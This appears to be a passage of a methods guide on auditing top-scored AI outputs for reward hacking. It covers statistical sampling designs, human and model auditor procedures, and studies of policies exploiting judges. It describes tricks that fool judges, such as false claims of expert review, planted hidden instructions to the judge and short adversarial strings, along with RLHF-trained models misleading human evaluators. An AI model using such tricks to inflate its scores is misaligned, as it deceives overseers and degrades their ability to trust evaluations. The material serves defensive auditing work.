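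In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, using a single process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters as the only source of reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 during training, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. They then tested the policy on AIME 2025 problems. The untrained policy's solutions had an average reward of 0.246 and the trained policy's had 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions while keeping the mathematics lowered their average to 0.472, a loss of 0.169, or 43% of the gain.

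The experiment did not fully control for the possibility that rephrasing lowers this model's scores for any text, including solutions by the untrained policy. In a separate test, rephrasing ordinary solutions changed most scores by less than 0.1, but that test used two larger reward models. If rephrasing alone lowered scores by 0.05, the share due to style would fall from 43% to about 30%.

The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, possibly because of the kind of steps the policy wrote. It did not reflect better mathematics, since almost all the answers were still wrong. The 43% is a share of the average reward gain, not the share of solutions that contained an exploit. With a different process reward model, the policy ended up writing a single sentence that promised to solve the problem step by step, and got full marks for it. An auditor could recognize that exploit just by reading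 the sentence, and would learn very little from rephrasing it.

### Drawing up and ranking a list of tricks

Auditors find tricks faster if they know what to look for, and published taxonomies are a good start. Wang and colleagues took their planted biases from earlier taxonomies: favoured words, blessing phrases, self-praise and particular formats. Auditors can also look for phrases that are more common in the top slice than below it, then test them by re-scoring. They can also search the judge's own likely outputs for short strings that fool it, as researchers did in work described by Gupta and Joshi. These strings pushed false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Realistic strings were less effective, fooling Llama-based judges between 27.5% and 58% of the time and judges built on Qwen or Gemma no more than 23% of the time.

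A long list of tricks needs ranking, both by how easily each trick fools the judge and by how likely the policy is to write it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested whether the two together could predict which trick a policy would exploit first. For each trick, they multiplied the policy's propensity, or how often it produced the trick before training, by the judge's false-positive rate for that trick, and called the product exposure.

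The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered mathematics problems, and judges compared its answers with a reference. The tricks were 14 patterns of junk answer, such as a lone "{" or a bare claim to be correct. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of outputs in which it got a wrong answer past the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure was the first to be exploited in all 12, while the pattern with the highest false-positive rate was first in 6 and the one with the highest propensity in 2. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

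Exposure also predicted the winning pattern in nine of ten further runs. In six of them, Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns for which exposure and one of the simpler measures predicted different winners, and exposure was right every time. In the other four, they blocked one pattern, and exposure predicted the winner in three. In the fourth, the predicted pattern did not win. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% acceptance rate for the starting policy's outputs. Under GRPO, a pattern spreads only if it does clearly better than the policy's usual answers.

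All this evidence comes from one small policy. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy fell into any of the 14 families, so Lyu and colleagues planted examples in its fine-tuning data. These made up about a quarter of the data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs. The 12 successes also share only three starting policies. Three comparison runs without planted patterns led to no exploitation. The study is good evidence about which known trick a policy will exploit first, but it doesn't show whether a larger policy would find a trick that isn't on the list, so auditors should also read some answers without the list.

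Exposure measured before training can also go out of date. In three of the two-pattern runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by the end of training, and the judge accepted the second more often. In Wang and colleagues' work with rubric judges, training took between 68 and 478 steps to find six of the eight planted biases and never found the other two. It tended to find a bias later when the feature the judge favoured was rarer in good answers than in poor ones.

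An audit team should therefore measure propensity on the policy's current outputs. For a judge that gives graded scores, the team can replace the false-positive rate with the average number of points the trick adds, as measured by re-scoring. If 2% of the developer's 10,000 answers claim expert review and the claim adds 2.0 points, the trick raises the average score by 0.04 points. A hidden instruction to the judge might add 5 points but appear in only one answer. It would raise the average by 0.0005 points, so the auditors can give it much lower priority.

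## Choosing which outputs to audit

Before auditors read any outputs, the team has to define the population whose exploit rate it wants to estimate, then draw a sample whose findings generalize to the rest of that population.

### The population and the period

In the running example, the main population is the 500 top-scored answers. A company that runs a chatbot might care more about all the answers its users received last month.

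The team also has to decide whether to count prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. According to the card, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. The four prompts could have produced between four and 20 harmful responses, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. Users would want to know the rate per response because they receive individual responses.

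The list from which a team draws its sample, called the sampling frame, should contain every output in the population, but gaps are easy to overlook. If a judge sometimes replies in a format that the scoring script cannot read, and the script drops those outputs, the audit leaves them out too. Pinterest has a similar problem with new posts that its safety models have not yet scored. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest's measurement system gives such posts a typical risk score, often the day's median, so that they can still enter the sample.

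Similarly, the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the United States, told auditors in its guidance to give every item a chance of selection and ideally to draw from the entire period under audit. This is harder with a policy in training because the policy changes over the period. In some of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, one exploited pattern had replaced another by the end. A sample of the final day's outputs would have missed the first pattern, and a sample from the whole run would have given an average that might not fit any version of the policy. It is better to sample each version separately, or at least to record which version wrote each output. The running example avoids this problem because one version wrote all 10,000 answers.

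### Where to put the cutoff

A cutoff can be an absolute score, a percentile or a rank within each prompt. The safest choice is the rule the developer uses to select outputs, since the audit is meant to describe the outputs that rule selects.

An absolute cutoff, such as 9.0 out of 10, suits a developer who keeps every answer above a fixed score. The number of answers that pass will vary, and the cutoff means something different if anyone changes the judge or its prompt. A percentile cutoff fixes the number of answers, so the audit is easier to plan, but it selects the top 5% even when none of the answers are good. The running example uses a percentile because the developer wants 500 training examples.

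A cutoff within each prompt suits best-of-n selection and GRPO, which both compare answers to the same prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, show how much the comparison matters. Suppose that a pass-or-fail check accepts k of a prompt's K answers. After GRPO's adjustment for the group's average and spread, each accepted answer has a score of

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k)).

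In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the answers to the same prompt, divided by their standard deviation. With 16 answers and a pass/fail judge, a passing answer's advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one to pass and 0.97 if eight pass. Training therefore reinforces an exploit almost four times as strongly when it is the only answer to pass as when it is one of eight, and a lone pass is most likely on hard prompts. If the judge gives graded scores, a single cutoff across all prompts would tend to miss these cases, so for a policy in GRPO training the team could instead sample from the answers that scored well above their own group's average.

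The developer also needs a rule for ties at the cutoff. Suppose 440 of the 10,000 answers score above 9.0 and another 150 score exactly 9.0. If the top slice has room for only 60 of the 150, the developer should pick them at random. If the questions are sorted by topic, taking the first 60 in the file could fill those places with answers from one specialty. The other 90 belong among the 9,500 answers outside the top slice. An answer stays in the top slice even if later re-scoring gives it 8.8, because the developer selected it on its first score.

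With best-of-n selection, the population is the winners, and the team can audit all of them if there are few enough. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) did this for GPU programs written by five AI models, each of which wrote five programs per problem. Of the winners, 453 passed hidden correctness tests and ran faster than the standard version. Two model auditors read all 453, and six programs had flags from both. A manual review classified four of those six (0.9% of the 453) as genuine hacks. This rate has no sampling error, but it could be too low, since 42 other programs had a flag from only one auditor.

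Auditing some losing drafts as well shows whether the judge's selection raises the exploit rate. If 12% of winners contain an exploit and only 3% of losing drafts for the same prompts do, the judge tends to pick drafts with exploits. If both figures are 12%, the policy writes exploits often, but the judge's selection isn't making them more common among the winners.

### Many answers to the same prompt

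Answers to the same prompt often share a fault. If the policy generates 20 answers to a question about drug interactions, it may misinterpret the question in all of them, and an auditor who reads all 20 learns little more than from reading one.

The usual measure of this similarity is the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are always all faulty or all sound. If a team samples prompts and audits m answers to each, the variance of its estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

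design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. Suppose ρ is 0.25 and the team has time for 200 audits. Reading 20 answers to each of ten prompts gives a design effect of 5.75 and an effective sample size of about 35, while reading one answer to each of 200 prompts gives an effective sample size of 200.

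The loss can be as large in real evaluations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to only 350 prompts. With an intraclass correlation of 0.171, the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 answers, 20 to each prompt, were equivalent to 407 independent ones. But clustering had almost no effect on the variance in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which examined human preference votes from Arena, a public site for comparing models where users rarely repeat a prompt.

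A simple random sample of answers needs no correction for clustering if the team only wants the rate in the set it sampled from. For predicting the rate on new prompts, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors when several of the sampled answers share a prompt. In the running example, each of the 10,000 answers responds to a different question, but the questions themselves may be clustered. Kaur points out that test prompts often come from a small number of templates, and near-identical questions can produce near-identical faults.

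### Samples from outside the top slice

A team that audits only the top slice can't tell whether the faults it finds are specific to high-scored answers. If auditors find a fault in 24% of the top slice, the judge may be rewarding those faults, or the policy may make such mistakes in about a quarter of all its outputs. Auditing a random sample from below the cutoff helps distinguish these explanations. It also catches exploits that raise a score but not enough to reach the top slice, and it lets the team estimate how often exploits occur across all outputs.

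It also helps to compare the trained policy's outputs with a sample from the policy before it was trained against the judge. The original policy answers the same prompts, the same judge scores its answers, and the auditors read some of them. For example, 6% of the trained policy's answers might falsely claim expert review. If the original policy almost never made that claim, this suggests that training taught the policy to make it. If the original policy made the claim just as often, training is probably not the cause.

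The two samples have to come from comparable parts of the ranking, because faults are concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs even without training. An auditor who compared the trained policy's top 5% with a random sample from the original policy would mistake an effect of selection for an effect of training. The running example has no sample from a trained policy because the developer has not yet trained on the 500 answers. If the developer does, the 10,000 answers can serve as the baseline for the next audit.

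### Keeping the scores from the auditors

Auditors should not know an answer's score or which part of the ranking it came from. An auditor who sees a score of 9.6 out of 10 may assume that the answer is sound. One who knows that the top-scoring answers are under suspicion may search those for exploits and skim the rest. In both cases, part of the difference between the samples would come from the auditors' expectations.

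The remedy is to remove the scores and present all the answers in random order. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) did not tell its model auditors which system had written a translation or where it fell in the study's own risk ranking. *KernelBench-Verified* did less to blind its auditors, who saw how much faster each program ran than the standard version. An eightfold speedup invites suspicion, so the auditors may have been stricter with the fastest programs.

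Blinding is never perfect, since auditors may recognize top-scored answers because they are longer or more polished. Counterfactual re-scoring requires the scores, so someone other than the auditors should do it after the auditors have submitted their findings. Nobody should replace a sampled answer because it is long or hard to assess, since those answers may be the most likely to contain faults.

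### Three ways to draw the sample

An output's inclusion probability is the chance that the sampling method selects it. In a simple random sample of 400 from the 10,000 answers, every answer has an inclusion probability of 4%, so each sampled answer represents 25 answers, the inverse of 4%. This method is easy to carry out and defend, but only about 20 of the 400 would come from the top slice.

Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The strata here are the top 500 and the other 9,500. The estimate for the whole population weights each stratum's rate by its share of the population:

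overall rate = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h,

where N_h is the number of outputs in stratum h, N is the total and p_h is the rate in that stratum's sample. The variance of the estimate is approximately

Σ (N_h / N)² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h,

where n_h is the number of outputs audited in stratum h. The factor (1 − n_h / N_h) shrinks the error when the sample is a large part of the stratum.

Suppose that 10% of the top slice and 0.5% of the other answers contain an exploit, and that auditors find every one. The table compares four ways to allocate 400 audits.

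| Design | Audits above and below the cutoff | Standard error, top slice | Standard error, all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 20 and 380 | 6.7 points | 0.48 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 20 and 380 | 6.6 points | 0.47 points |
| Stratified, for the best overall estimate | 73 and 327 | 3.2 points | 0.40 points |
| Stratified, equal numbers | 200 and 200 | 1.6 points | 0.48 points |

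The running example uses the last design, with 200 answers drawn at random from the top 500 and 200 from the other 9,500. The inclusion probabilities are 40% and about 2.1%, so each audited answer from the top slice represents 2.5 answers, and each one from below it represents 47.5. Under these assumptions, the top-slice estimate is about four times as precise as one from a simple random sample, and the overall estimate is no worse.

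Auditing equal numbers of outputs from each stratum can be a poor choice for other purposes. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, stratified by the model's stated confidence. With 200 audits, the typical error in estimating the model's accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation and 2.46 points with allocation proportional to stratum size. By the usual formula, a simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than not stratifying. The model was highly confident about most answers, and equal allocation used most of the audits on the few others.

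The third design in the table, Neyman allocation, assigns audits to each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. That standard deviation isn't known beforehand, so Choi and colleagues suggest estimating it from a pilot of about ten outputs per stratum. Their estimator keeps the pilot results separate from the later ones, because pooling them can bias the estimate when the pilot determined how many more outputs to audit.

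A pilot that small is of little use when exploits are rare. If 0.5% of answers below the cutoff contain one, a pilot of ten will find none about 95% of the time. Choi and colleagues avoid an estimate of zero by adding half a finding to the count and one output to the total, but here that would give 4.5%, nine times the true rate. Optimizing the allocation may not save many reviews anyway. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), having humans review a different share of outputs in each of two strata reduced the number of reviews by up to 12.9%, in a case where a model judge predicted human ratings well in one stratum and badly in the other.

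### Sampling suspicious outputs more often

Importance sampling gives each output its own chance of selection, usually a higher one for outputs that look suspicious. Auditors then weight each finding by the inverse of that chance, so an output twice as likely to be sampled counts half as much.

Pinterest uses a version of this to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. It is more likely to select posts with more views and posts with higher risk scores from its safety models. The risk score affects only the selection, and a separate model decides whether a post breaks the rules. Dobi and colleagues report that adding the risk score made rule-breaking posts 6 to 11 times more common in the sample than selecting by views alone did. An audit team could similarly use a list of known tricks, for example by making answers that mention expert review more likely to be selected.

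But relying too heavily on the risk score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to different powers. The unmodified score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score, and squaring it narrowed the interval by about a further 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score, because a few low-risk posts with very large weights dominated the estimate.

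In the running example, if an ordinary-looking answer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection is sampled and contains an exploit, it counts as 1,000 answers and adds ten percentage points to the estimated overall rate. If no such answers enter the sample, the estimate is too low. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports both problems in cases where the sampling method had reached few of the failures that actually occur. Importance sampling then gave estimates far below the directly counted rate, or far above it when one rare failure appeared in the sample.

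Two precautions are standard. Every output that might contain an exploit must have some chance of selection. Pinterest ensures this by adding a small constant to the risk score. The team can also draw part of the sample at random, regardless of suspicion. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses such a mixture to limit the weights. If a fifth of the 400 audits are a simple random draw, no audited answer represents more than about 125 answers, so a single surprising find adds at most about 1.25 percentage points to the estimated exploit rate.

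Teams can also combine the two methods by dividing outputs into strata and favouring suspicious ones within each. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this on image and tabular classifiers. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, importance sampling alone was 0.92 times as efficient as simple random sampling, while the combination was 1.65 times as efficient. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 80 labels, importance sampling alone was 3.44 times as efficient as simple random sampling, and the combination was 2.20 times as efficient. The result depends on how well the suspicion score predicts faults, which a team auditing a new policy usually doesn't know. Two strata with random sampling in each are a sensible choice for a first audit.

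### Why the riskiest cases give no rate

Metzger's translation study shows how misleading unweighted results can be. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, producing 46,479 translations. Metzger ranked these by signs of risk, such as rare vocabulary in the original. The audit covered the 500 riskiest translations and a sample of 500 from each of five other strata. Three stronger language models, which could consult a human translation, labelled the errors by majority vote.

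| Risk rank | Translations | Audited | Share with major errors | Estimated number with major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 500 | 500 | 500 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 4.6% | 405 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 3.4% | 316 |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 1.4% | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 1.8% | 167 |

The estimates in the last column add up to about 1,363 translations with major errors, or 2.9% of all 46,479. The rates in the whole audited sample (6.9%) and the riskiest 500 (28%) both overstate the overall rate. The riskiest 500 contained only about a tenth of the translations with major errors, so a team that fixed every error it found there would have left roughly 1,200 uncorrected.

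Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also labelled 500 of the audited translations by hand and found major errors in 91 (18%). Most of the 500 were chosen because they were difficult, such as those on which different signals disagreed. They were a good test of whether the model auditors' labels were reliable, but Metzger did not use them to estimate a rate. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether AI agents take planted shortcuts. Its two model judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but in a separate check both matched the human label on only 19 of 25 clear-cut cases (76%). The human labellers had concentrated on runs that were hard to judge, so the paper likewise does not treat 76% as the judges' accuracy.

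Financial auditors make the same distinction. The UK accounting regulator's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (FRC) lists selecting specific items as a separate method from sampling. Hand-picking is still the quickest way to find new exploits. Li and colleagues used a related approach to correct a policy during training on programming problems. They checked accepted answers first on the prompts where the fewest answers had passed, and exploits almost disappeared within about ten training steps. When they checked prompts in random order under the same budget rule, 36% to 52% of answers still contained an exploit late in training. But they measured those rates with a separate, stricter check on every answer.

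Suppose someone searches the developer's top slice of 500 answers for the word "verified", finds 40 answers and confirms an exploit in 30 of them. This shows that at least 6% of the slice contains an exploit, but the 75% rate among the 40 can't be assumed to hold for the other 460. The team can also treat the 40 answers as a separate stratum with an inclusion probability of 100% and draw a random sample from the other 460. The hand-picked cases then contribute to the estimate without distorting it.

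### How many outputs to audit

One way to choose a sample size is to ask how many outputs auditors must read to be fairly sure of finding at least one exploit. If a share π of outputs contain an exploit and auditors find a share r of those they read, each audited output has a probability π × r of producing a genuine finding. The chance of at least one among n independent outputs is 1 − (1 − πr)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the team needs

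n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − πr).

With an exploit rate of 2% and a recall of 50%, πr is 0.01 and auditors need to read n = 299 outputs. Auditors with perfect recall would need to read 149. The approximation n ≈ 3 / (πr) gives 300 and 150 for these two cases. If the exploit rate is 0.5% and recall is still 50%, n rises to 1,197.

Veterinary authorities use the same calculation to show that a country is probably free of a disease. *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes a survey designed to detect a parasitic tapeworm if at least 1% of animals carried it. The survey needed 383 samples if the test detected 78% of infections, as expected, and 393 in the worst case of 76%. An audit team should allow a much wider margin, because it may have no idea what share of flaws its auditors catch until it tests them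 with planted ones.

The formula slightly overstates the number needed for a small population. If ten of the 500 answers in the top slice (2%) contain an exploit, auditors with 50% recall need to read about 260 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit. Reading 200, as in the running example, gives them a chance of about 89%. If the true rate is 10%, they are almost certain to find some.

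The sample below the cutoff is less informative. If 0.5% of the answers there are exploits and auditors recognize half of those they see, they would find none in their 200 answers about 61% of the time. Finding none would rule out only rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, and 3% of the 9,500 answers is around 280, which could be more exploits than the entire top slice contains. That uncertainty is acceptable for a developer who will discard these answers, but a developer planning to use GRPO, which learns from every answer, should move some of the audits below the cutoff.

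Finding one exploit doesn't show that the exploit rate is above 2%. Even if only one answer in 500 contained an exploit, auditors might happen to draw that one. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* warns that a positive result in a disease survey of this kind can't show that the rate is above the chosen threshold, although a clean result can show that it is below.

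## How human and model auditors search an output for faults

The developer's auditors have 400 medical answers to read, in random order and without scores. A quick read will rarely show what is wrong with the top-scored answers, because they all looked good to a model judge. Auditors need a procedure that makes them verify things the judge may have accepted without checking.

### A human audit, step by step

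In an invented example, a parent writes that her four-year-old, who weighs 16 kg, has chickenpox and a fever. She asks how much paracetamol to give and whether she can give ibuprofen too. The answer recommends 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, or 240 mg, and converts this to 20 ml of a liquid containing 120 mg per 5 ml. It adds that a national guideline recommends alternating paracetamol with ibuprofen. It ends, "A paediatric pharmacist has checked this dose."

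The auditor reads the question first and notes what a good answer would have to cover, before the answer's own choice of topics can influence the list. The audit then has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that are each true or false on their own. The dosing advice contains three: the dose per kilogram, the dose for this child and the volume of liquid.
2. Open the sources. The guideline exists, but it suggests alternating the drugs only if the child is still distressed before the next dose is due. The citation doesn't support the claim.
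3. Redo the key steps. At 120 mg per 5 ml, 240 mg is 10 ml, so the answer has doubled the dose.
4. Compare the answer with the question. The answer deals with fever in general and overlooks the chickenpox. Doctors usually advise against ibuprofen for children with chickenpox because of a link with serious skin infections.
5. Look for text addressed to the judge. There was no pharmacist, so the auditor copies out the last sentence for re-scoring.

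The search for tricks comes last because many tricks are easy to spot, and an auditor who has found one may stop reading closely. In this example, the doubled dose matters far more to the child than the sentence about the pharmacist. Auditors should also finish all five steps after finding a serious fault, since the answer may contain an exploit too.

Checking every claim in a long research report could take days, so the auditor can instead check every claim a reader might act on and a random sample of the rest, and record which claims nobody checked.

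### An experiment with misled evaluators

People can follow a sensible procedure and still approve bad outputs. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model against a reward model that imitates human ratings. Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train two 7-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, and asked people to check the models' outputs from before and after training.

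In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and each saw a question only once.

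| Task and reward | Evaluation errors, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training, but the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fair. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

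### Why outputs trained for approval are harder to audit

Before training, the question-answering model's faults were often easy to spot. It might start by defending answer A and end by defending B, or invent evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were consistent, its invented quotations and statistics were plausible, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

Evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests to check programs, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full test suite. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite, yet its error was easier to find because the code was better organized.

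Training against a reward tends to remove the faults that lower the reward and leave the others. If auditors rely on the same cues as the reward, they will miss the faults that remain. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests because evaluators in a pilot study had used such tests, so the reward and the evaluators relied on very similar cues. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. An audit therefore needs checks that the judge didn't make, such as opening a cited source when the judge read only the citation.

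### How well the experiment has held up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious problems in the question-answering part of the original paper. The training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward models never saw the passage. A model trained this way can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

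Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they still found no reward hacking, so the original result looks fragile. The programming part had milder flaws, such as code that cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

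In a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said that popular training software often shortens inputs. They also said they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate human raters who have no time to check a long text. The critics object that the original paper mentions neither choice.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. However, it didn't repeat the human study, and the evaluators' errors were real. People who could read the passage approved more wrong answers after the model had trained against a reward that couldn't check those answers. Many model judges can't check what they score either, for example when they score a citation without opening the source. The experiment is a fair warning for audits of such judges, but the size of the effect may not carry over from small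 models and three-minute readings.

### Time, expertise and pay

Three minutes was too short for the task, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take around 15 minutes to read. The benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. An audit team should time a few complete audits before setting a budget. If a medical answer takes 30 minutes on average, the developer's 400 answers need 200 hours. An auditor who runs out of time should mark the answer as unfinished, because counting it as sound would lower the estimated fault rate.

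Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more expert evaluators would have done better. In the chickenpox example, a careful non-specialist could find that the guideline didn't support the claim and that the volume was wrong. Noticing the missing ibuprofen warning takes medical knowledge, because the answer contains no clue that it's missing. A team can save money by having research assistants check sources and arithmetic, so that doctors spend their time on faults only a doctor would notice.

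Pay can distort the confidence that evaluators report. In the programming task, evaluators earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. At 75% confidence, they earned $4 and $2. On average, claiming full confidence paid better than claiming 75% for anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Wen and colleagues designed the scheme to discourage undecided answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a probability.

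Paying auditors only for confirmed findings would create a similar problem, since they could flag everything and leave someone else to check it. The team can pay for time, add a bonus for each finding that a second person confirms, and deduct an amount for each one that person rejects. With a $10 bonus and a $5 deduction, flagging a passage pays only if the auditor thinks it is more than one-third likely to be a genuine fault.

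### Second readings and disagreements

A single reading can't show how much the verdict depends on the reader. Yet *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers which found that most of their methods sections gave no figures for agreement between human raters. In the programming experiment, different evaluators' verdicts on the same programs correlated at only 0.63.

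A second auditor should read a random sample of at least a fifth of the answers without seeing the first auditor's findings. A third person settles the disagreements. This adjudicator sees each quoted passage and the evidence against it, but not who flagged it or how many people did. A majority vote would be a poor substitute because it could dismiss a real error, such as a doubled dose, that one auditor proved and two others missed.

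Other disagreements arise when two auditors see the same passage but code it differently, usually because the coding guide is unclear. The team should fix the guide and then recheck earlier answers that the change affects.

Auditors should write down their reasons as they judge each answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. An auditor who is asked a week later why an answer passed may sincerely explain a verdict they never gave. Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. They detected nearly all swaps when their earlier reasoning was still in view, but missed more than half once Wu removed it. Under explicit social pressure, they almost always gave in. A model doing a second reading should therefore not see the judge's verdict or the first auditor's.

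### How to set up a model auditor

A model auditor should be prompted to find specific faults instead of rating how good the answer is, as a judge does. The auditor gets the question, the answer and the coding guide, and returns a list of findings. Each finding includes the exact passage, a code, a severity level and the evidence that the passage is wrong. The prompt should allow an empty list, since a model told to expect a fault may invent one.

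The auditor also needs a search engine, a way to open documents and a calculator or code interpreter. Without them it can only assess whether a claim sounds right, which the judge has already done. An ordinary program can then check that each passage the auditor quotes from the answer appears there word for word, and that each quotation from a source appears in the document the auditor opened. These checks remove some invented findings before anyone spends time on them.

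Auditing an output in several passes helps if the passes differ. A judge that repeats a judgment often repeats its mistake, as Iyengar's results on repeated votes showed, and an auditor may well do the same. One pass could check the sources and another the calculations. A third could compare the answer with the question without using the rubric, which makes it easier to see faults the rubric leaves out. For a further pass, the team can remove every statement the answer makes about its own quality, so that claims that fooled the judge can't also fool the auditor.

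Auditors can detect some tricks only by comparing many outputs. For example, a blessing at the end of an answer looks polite until the auditor sees that 300 answers end with one. Wang and colleagues built an auditing agent to find such patterns. It receives the log of a training run, with prompts, outputs, rubrics and the judge's total scores, but no information about the bias they had planted in the judge. The agent compares early outputs with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, counts how often the feature appears and narrows down when it began to spread. It then reads high-scoring samples to check the hypothesis, and does not flag the run if no hypothesis holds up.

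The agent detected the hacking in all six runs in which a planted bias had taken hold. Two simpler monitors, which examined each training step separately, missed it in three of the six, and showing one of them the scores didn't help. General-purpose coding agents also noticed the hacking in every run, but were less accurate about when it started. One of them put the start at step 158 when it was actually around step 460. Since all six runs contained hacking, the test can't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

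Gupta and Joshi cite a related result on detecting synthetic hacks by coding agents. A model's macro-F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when the model could compare ten runs. For semantic hacks, the score stayed between 0 and 0.4.

Wang and colleagues' agent finds when a trick began to spread, but it doesn't estimate the share of outputs with faults. An audit team could use such an agent to find tricks to add to the team's list. Because the agent sees the scores, a separate auditor blinded to them should still read the sampled answers.

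### A trained auditor that reads the judge's activations

An auditor can also examine the judge's activations, the values it computes internally. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a small classifier on the activations a reward model computes just before it produces a score. A second model, the Hacker, learned to write responses that got high rewards and that the classifier misclassified as genuine. The classifier and the Hacker trained against each other while the reward model stayed fixed.

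The classifier needed examples of both kinds. For the genuine ones, Beigi and colleagues used responses that people had preferred in existing data. To pick out exploits among the Hacker's responses, they scored each one by

S = (1 − C) × G.

G measures how far the reward for the Hacker's response exceeds the reward for the human-preferred response to the same prompt, and is zero if it doesn't exceed it. C compares the direction in activation space from the rejected response to the preferred one with the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's, and is close to 1 if they point the same way. S is therefore high when the Hacker's response gets a higher reward than the preferred one without making the kind of improvement that people chose.

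Beigi and colleagues then tested the classifier on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The exploits involved flattery, excessive length or cheating on programming tests.

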